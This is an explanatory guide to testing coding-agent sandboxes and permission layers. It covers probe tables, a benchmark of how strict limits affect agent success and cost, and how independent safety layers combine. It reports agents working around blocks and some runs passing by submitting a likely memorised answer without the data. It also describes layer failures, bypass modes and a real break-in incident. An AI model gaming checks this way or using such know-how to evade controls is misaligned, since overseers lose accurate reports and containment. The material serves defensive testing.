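Several safeguards in the team's policy can fail without an error message, so somebody has to try the forbidden actions and confirm that they are blocked. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes its test agents' break-ins at three organisations to a misconfiguration that left supposedly offline machines connected to the internet. It suggests that checking every internet path beforehand might have prevented the break-ins.

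### An acceptance test with harmless probes

An acceptance test is a fixed set of checks that a system must pass before people rely on it. The open-source project Apache Magpie ends its set-up instructions for Claude Code with an acceptance test, which checks that the installation blocks what it is supposed to block.

The team of 20 needs three things for its own test: a file of invented text called `~/probe-secret.txt`, a dummy `.env` in place of the real one, and a small web server that the team controls and has not put on any allowlist. The probes below are for Claude Code on a laptop with the team's managed settings.

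| Probe | Expected result | Sign of failure | When to repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Write outside the workspace.** The agent runs `touch ~/sandbox-probe`. | "Read-only file system" on Linux, "Operation not permitted" on macOS | The file exists | After each update of the harness or operating system, and on every new laptop |
| **Read a dummy secret.** The agent runs `cat ~/probe-secret.txt`, then opens `.env` with its file-reading tool. | Both attempts fail | The invented text appears in the session | After any change to the read rules |
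| **Contact an unlisted host.** The agent runs `curl https://probe.example.com`. | The proxy answers with error 403 | The test server logs a request | After any change to the allowlist |
| **Push to a protected branch.** A developer pushes an empty commit to the main branch. | The hosting service rejects it | The commit appears on the main branch | After any change to branch rules, administrators or tokens |
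| **Start without the sandbox.** Somebody starts Claude Code on a disposable Linux virtual machine that lacks bubblewrap. | Claude Code exits | A session opens | After each harness update or change to the managed settings |
| **Restore a deleted file.** The agent deletes a committed file and an ignored one, and the developer restores both. | Both files match their earlier checksums, which are short codes computed from the content | A file is missing or different | Every month, and after any change to the backups |

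Each test of a prohibited action needs a matching test of a permitted one, such as writing inside the workspace or downloading from the package mirror. Otherwise, a laptop with a broken network connection would pass the network test.

A probe tests the sandbox only if the command reaches it. The agent may refuse to open a file called `probe-secret.txt`, or auto mode may block the command first, and neither counts as a pass. The developer should therefore run the probes in manual mode, approve each command and read its error message. If Claude asks to retry a blocked probe outside the sandbox, Anthropic advises declining. The team's settings forbid such retries, so the request would be a sign that the settings haven't loaded.

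Results also depend on where the agent runs. The sandbox is off in the team's development container, so `touch ~/sandbox-probe` should succeed there, but the file must not appear on the laptop.

The secret probe may reveal a gap in the policy. If the developer also asks the file-reading tool to open `~/probe-secret.txt`, the read could succeed, because the team's only rule for that tool covers `.env`. Claude Code's `blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories` setting addresses this and also hides the home directory from sandboxed commands.

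A person has to run the push probe because the team's agents have no credential for pushing, so an agent's attempt would fail whether or not the branch was protected. An administrator should try it too, since GitHub exempts administrators from branch protection by default. The probe's commit changes no files, and every release needs a second person's approval, so a push that gets through does little harm. In Claude Code's cloud sessions, the agent can make the attempt itself. *Claude Code Sandboxing* describes a proxy in those sessions that adds the real access token only after checking that the agent is pushing to its configured branch.

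Masked credentials need their own test. Claude Code can search a file for a pattern and hide just the secret that matches, but if nothing matches, it leaves the real file readable by default. Running `cat` on the file inside the sandbox should show a placeholder on Linux and fail on macOS. It's best to test with a dummy token, because a failed mask would send a real one to the model.

### Trying Codex's sandbox directly

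The `codex sandbox` command can run the same shell probes without involving a model. OpenAI documented these forms in June 2026:

```bash
codex sandbox linux touch ~/sandbox-probe
codex sandbox macos --log-denials touch ~/sandbox-probe
```

Both should fail when the developer runs them from the project directory, and `touch inside-probe` should succeed. `--log-denials` lists what the macOS sandbox blocked. `codex sandbox windows` is the equivalent command on Windows, and `--permissions-profile` followed by a name tests that permission profile.

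OpenAI warns that an older `sandbox_mode` setting can override a profile, so real sessions may not use a profile even if it passes its test. The developer should therefore repeat one probe in an ordinary session. The test command doesn't cover MCP servers or app connectors.

Teams have to repeat these tests because updates change what the harness does. Before version 2.1.260, for example, Claude Code's strict sandbox mode also covered commands that developers typed at the harness's shell prompt, but in later versions it usually doesn't. Before version 2.1.284, Claude Code's proxy connected to whatever address an allowed hostname resolved to, including addresses on the laptop itself. The team could put the shell probes in a script that reports an error if any fails, and run it after every update.

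### What strict limits cost in Boundary-Bench

Restrictions also get in the way of legitimate work. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, measured the cost with Boundary-Bench, an open-source add-on to an existing benchmark of 89 command-line tasks. They tested 12 pairs of model and harness at three policy levels:

- **Open.** The agent has administrator rights, unrestricted network access and a writable disk.
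- **Ordinary user.** The agent loses its administrator rights, and nothing else changes.
- **Strict.** The agent also can't regain those rights. It can reach only 205 listed domains and its harness's own service, and it can write only to the workspace, temporary directories and a few caches.

Each pair attempted every task three times at each level, for a total of 9,612 runs. Before each run, Boundary-Bench tried the forbidden operations, several ways around the limits, and some permitted operations. If a required check failed, it discarded the attempt and started again in a new sandbox. This prevented missing restrictions and broken sandboxes from affecting an agent's score.

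The table compares the open and strict levels. The cost is for one attempt at all 89 tasks.

| Model | Harness | Success, open | Success, strict | Change in points | Cost, open | Cost, strict | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 83.9% | 74.2% | −9.7 | $45.59 | $58.88 | +29.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Codex | 79.0% | 63.3% | −15.7 | $24.60 | $30.27 | +23.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Codex | 71.9% | 53.9% | −18.0 | $13.28 | $15.41 | +16.0% |
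| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Code | 73.4% | 55.1% | −18.3 | $113.89 | $138.21 | +21.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 74.9% | 63.3% | −11.6 | $123.44 | $164.23 | +33.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Claude Code | 79.0% | 67.8% | −11.2 | $316.44 | $375.30 | +18.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 77.5% | 65.2% | −12.3 | $215.26 | $290.11 | +34.8% |
| Kimi K3 | Terminus-2 | 72.3% | 54.7% | −17.6 | $24.93 | $36.62 | +46.9% |
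| GLM-5.2 | Terminus-2 | 73.4% | 55.8% | −17.6 | $30.12 | $39.40 | +30.8% |
| Qwen3.7 Max | Terminus-2 | 56.9% | 40.4% | −16.5 | $19.82 | $26.63 | +34.4% |
| MiniMax M3 | Terminus-2 | 59.6% | 44.2% | −15.4 | $19.34 | $26.26 | +35.8% |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok Build | 82.0% | 74.9% | −7.1 | $46.20 | $123.49 | +167.3% |

Every pair solved fewer tasks and cost more. With three attempts per task, small differences between pairs could be due to chance. The Fable 5 row also partly reflects Opus 4.8, because Anthropic's safety filters sent 29.9% of Fable 5's requests to that model.

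Seven tasks became impossible under the strict policy. Six require the agent to put software or settings in a directory that the policy makes read-only, and the seventh needs a file from a website that isn't on the list. Excluding these seven, success drops by between 2.4 points for Grok 4.5 and 13.5 points for Claude Sonnet 5.

On the other 82 tasks, the average success rate was 72.5% at the open level, 66.9% for an ordinary user and 65.1% under the strict policy. About three quarters of the loss came with the removal of administrator rights. An agent on a developer's laptop usually runs without those rights already, so adding the network and file limits may lower its success rate by only about 2 percentage points. However, the step from ordinary user to strict raised the monetary cost of the full set for ten of the 12 pairs.

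### How agents react to a blocked action

The agents in Boundary-Bench received no warning about the restrictions and discovered each one through an ordinary error message. They rarely gave up. On the 82 solvable tasks, the share of runs that stopped early and failed rose only from 2.4% to 2.7%. The share that ran out of time rose from 12.0% to 16.4%, and the share that finished with a wrong solution rose from 12.8% to 15.5%.

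About a third of the strict runs with complete logs (675 of 2,051) hit at least one block. Network limits caused 5,250 of the 5,800 blocked actions, mostly because of repeated attempts. Runs that hit network limits averaged 10.5 such blocks, and one run reached 171. Some of these repeats came from package installers, which retry automatically, so the count doesn't measure how determined the agents were. No agent repeated an attempt after a read-only or missing-privilege error.

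To find out where the extra money went, Davidovich and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna 100 times on each of two tasks at each of two levels, and read all 200 transcripts from the strict level. The typical cost roughly tripled on both tasks, while success stayed at 84% on one and fell from 90% to 29% on the other. In 97% of cases, the extra cost came from workarounds, in which the agent gave up on the blocked route and compiled its tools from source or looked for substitute data elsewhere.

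A workaround can produce a result that nobody else can use. On one statistics task, nearly every run computed the right values, but all 36 runs failed because no agent installed the software where another program could find it. On the task with the blocked website, 13 runs passed by submitting the expected number, although the agents couldn't download the data they needed to calculate it. The models may have memorised the answer, and the benchmark checked only the number. A team that finds a blocked download in an agent's log should check how the agent got its result.

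The team can often predict which tasks a strict policy will hinder. In 50 of the 82 solvable tasks, the benchmark's own solution still worked under the strict policy, and the agents' success rate fell only slightly, from 73.8% to 71.8%. In the other 32, the researchers had to write a new solution, and the success rate fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. Before giving the dependency upgrade to an agent, a developer could repeat the commands from the last upgrade inside the container. If the commands fail because a compiler is missing, adding it to the container image costs less than having an agent build one in every session.

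### Why one strict setting doesn't suit every model

Without restrictions, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 both solve more than 80% of the tasks, at a little over 60 cents per solved task. Under the strict policy, their success rates are still within a point of each other, but a solved task costs 89 cents with Sol and $1.85 with Grok.

Much of that gap comes from the seven impossible tasks. On those tasks, Grok's cost per attempt rose from $1.28 at the open level to about $48 under the strict policy, while Sol's rose from about $4 to $7. A spending limit per task would therefore save a team more money with Grok than with Sol. With a model such as Luna, whose cost rises little but whose success rate falls by 18 points, a team would do better to provide the missing tools or give the blocked tasks to another model.

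In the same harness, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 also perform almost equally at the open level, but Opus is 8 points ahead under the strict policy. The harness also affects success under the strict policy. Grok 4.5's success rate was 74.9% in Grok Build and 62.9% in Codex, while Luna's was 53.9% in Codex and 25.5% in Grok Build.

Boundary-Bench measures how restrictions affect a model's performance, not how much harm they prevent, so it can't show that a limit isn't worth having or that a team should loosen its policy until its favourite model does well. It does suggest that a team should choose its model based on performance under the policy it intends to use, and then adjust time limits, budgets and installed tools to that model.

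A team's own small trial can reveal only large problems. Suppose agents succeed in about 70% of runs and the team compares 30 runs with the policy to 30 without it. The standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 30), or about 12 percentage points, so a gap of less than about 23 points could easily be chance. The team will learn more from recording which commands failed and how many tokens each run used.

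### Combining miss rates

When two layers check a dangerous action, it causes harm only if both miss it. In Anthropic's test on real overeager actions, auto mode missed 17%. Suppose a second layer misses 10%. If the misses are independent, both layers miss 0.17 × 0.10 = 0.017, or 1.7%, of dangerous actions.

Independence means that the second layer is just as good at catching the actions the first one missed as it is at catching any others. In general, the combined rate is the first layer's miss rate multiplied by the second layer's miss rate on the actions that got past the first. For 1,000 dangerous actions, the results could be:

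| How the misses relate | Past the first layer | Past both layers | Combined miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| They never coincide | 170 | 0 | 0% |
| They are independent | 170 | 17 | 1.7% |
| Half of the second layer's misses also get past the first | 170 | 50 | 5% |
| All of the second layer's misses also get past the first | 170 | 100 | 10% |

With full overlap, the first layer adds nothing to the second. The combined rate can't exceed the lower of the two individual rates, so adding a second layer never raises the rate unless people become careless because they rely on the extra layer.

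In the experiment with 1,053 paid testers, 110 dangerous commands got past both auto mode and the testers, a combined miss rate of 10.4%. The rate would have been 9.5% if the misses had been independent. Some commands were evidently harder for both to catch, since the testers caught about one in seven of the commands that auto mode blocked but only about one in twenty of those it missed.

A sandbox's miss rate per action can be misleading, because a sandbox that is off lets everything through. Suppose 3 of the team's 20 developers have turned off the sandbox on their laptops, and 4 approve every prompt without reading it. If the two faults are unrelated, the expected number of developers with both is 20 × 3/20 × 4/20 = 0.6. If everyone who turned off the sandbox also approves everything, the number is 3. The second case is quite plausible, since a developer who is tired of interruptions has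 a reason to do both.

### What makes failures overlap

Layers tend to fail together when they depend on the same information. An ambiguous request can mislead the agent, the automatic check and the colleague who reviews the result, so adding another model to judge the result may help less than you would expect from its miss rate alone.

Layers can also share a setting. Unless an administrator has locked the relevant settings, turning on Claude Code's bypass mode weakens three layers at once: the developer gets almost no prompts, sandboxed commands can reach hosts outside the allowlist, and blocked commands can run again outside the sandbox. According to Anthropic, permanently approving a website for the web-fetching tool also lets shell commands reach it.

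One kernel flaw could defeat both a container and the sandbox inside it, so a team that wants two independent barriers would do better to put the sandbox in a virtual machine.

Overlap between layers is hardest to notice when they rely on the same assumption. Anthropic ran its security tests without the safeguards it normally applies to released models, a practice it considers safe only when the tests are properly contained. But the belief that the machines were offline was mistaken, so the tests had neither the safeguards nor proper containment.

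A classifier is best paired with a limit that requires no judgement, such as keeping the production password off the laptop. The two could still fail together if someone carelessly made an exception that put the password on the laptop and configured the classifier to treat the production server as trusted.

### Records for estimating overlap

Ordinary logs can't show how often two layers fail together, because a command usually stops at the first layer that blocks it. If auto mode refuses a command, the log doesn't record whether the sandbox would have blocked it too. The team therefore has to run test actions in a disposable environment, trying each one against every layer with the other layers off.

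For each planted action, the team should record whether a person considers it dangerous, what each layer decided, whether the action took effect, and which versions and settings were active. Codex's log export supplies part of this. According to OpenAI, the `codex.conversation_starts` event contains the model and the sandbox and approval policies, `codex.tool_decision` shows whether a call was approved or denied and whether the configuration or the user decided, and `codex.tool_result` shows whether the call succeeded. The team has to add the decisions of its network proxy and the hosting service.

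About 100 dangerous test actions are enough to distinguish full overlap from independent failures in the example. With full overlap, about 10 of them would get past both layers, and the chance that none would is less than 1 in 10,000. With independent failures, one or two would get through, and the chance of none is about 18%. Twenty actions are too few, because even with full overlap there's a 12% chance that none gets through. The estimate holds only for the kinds of action tested, so the team should include its own near misses as well as invented attacks.

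When a layer's log is missing, the team should mark its decision as unknown rather than count it as a catch or a miss. Davidovich and colleagues similarly counted blocked actions only in the 6,194 of 9,612 runs with complete records, because a shortened transcript can show that a block happened but can't rule one out.
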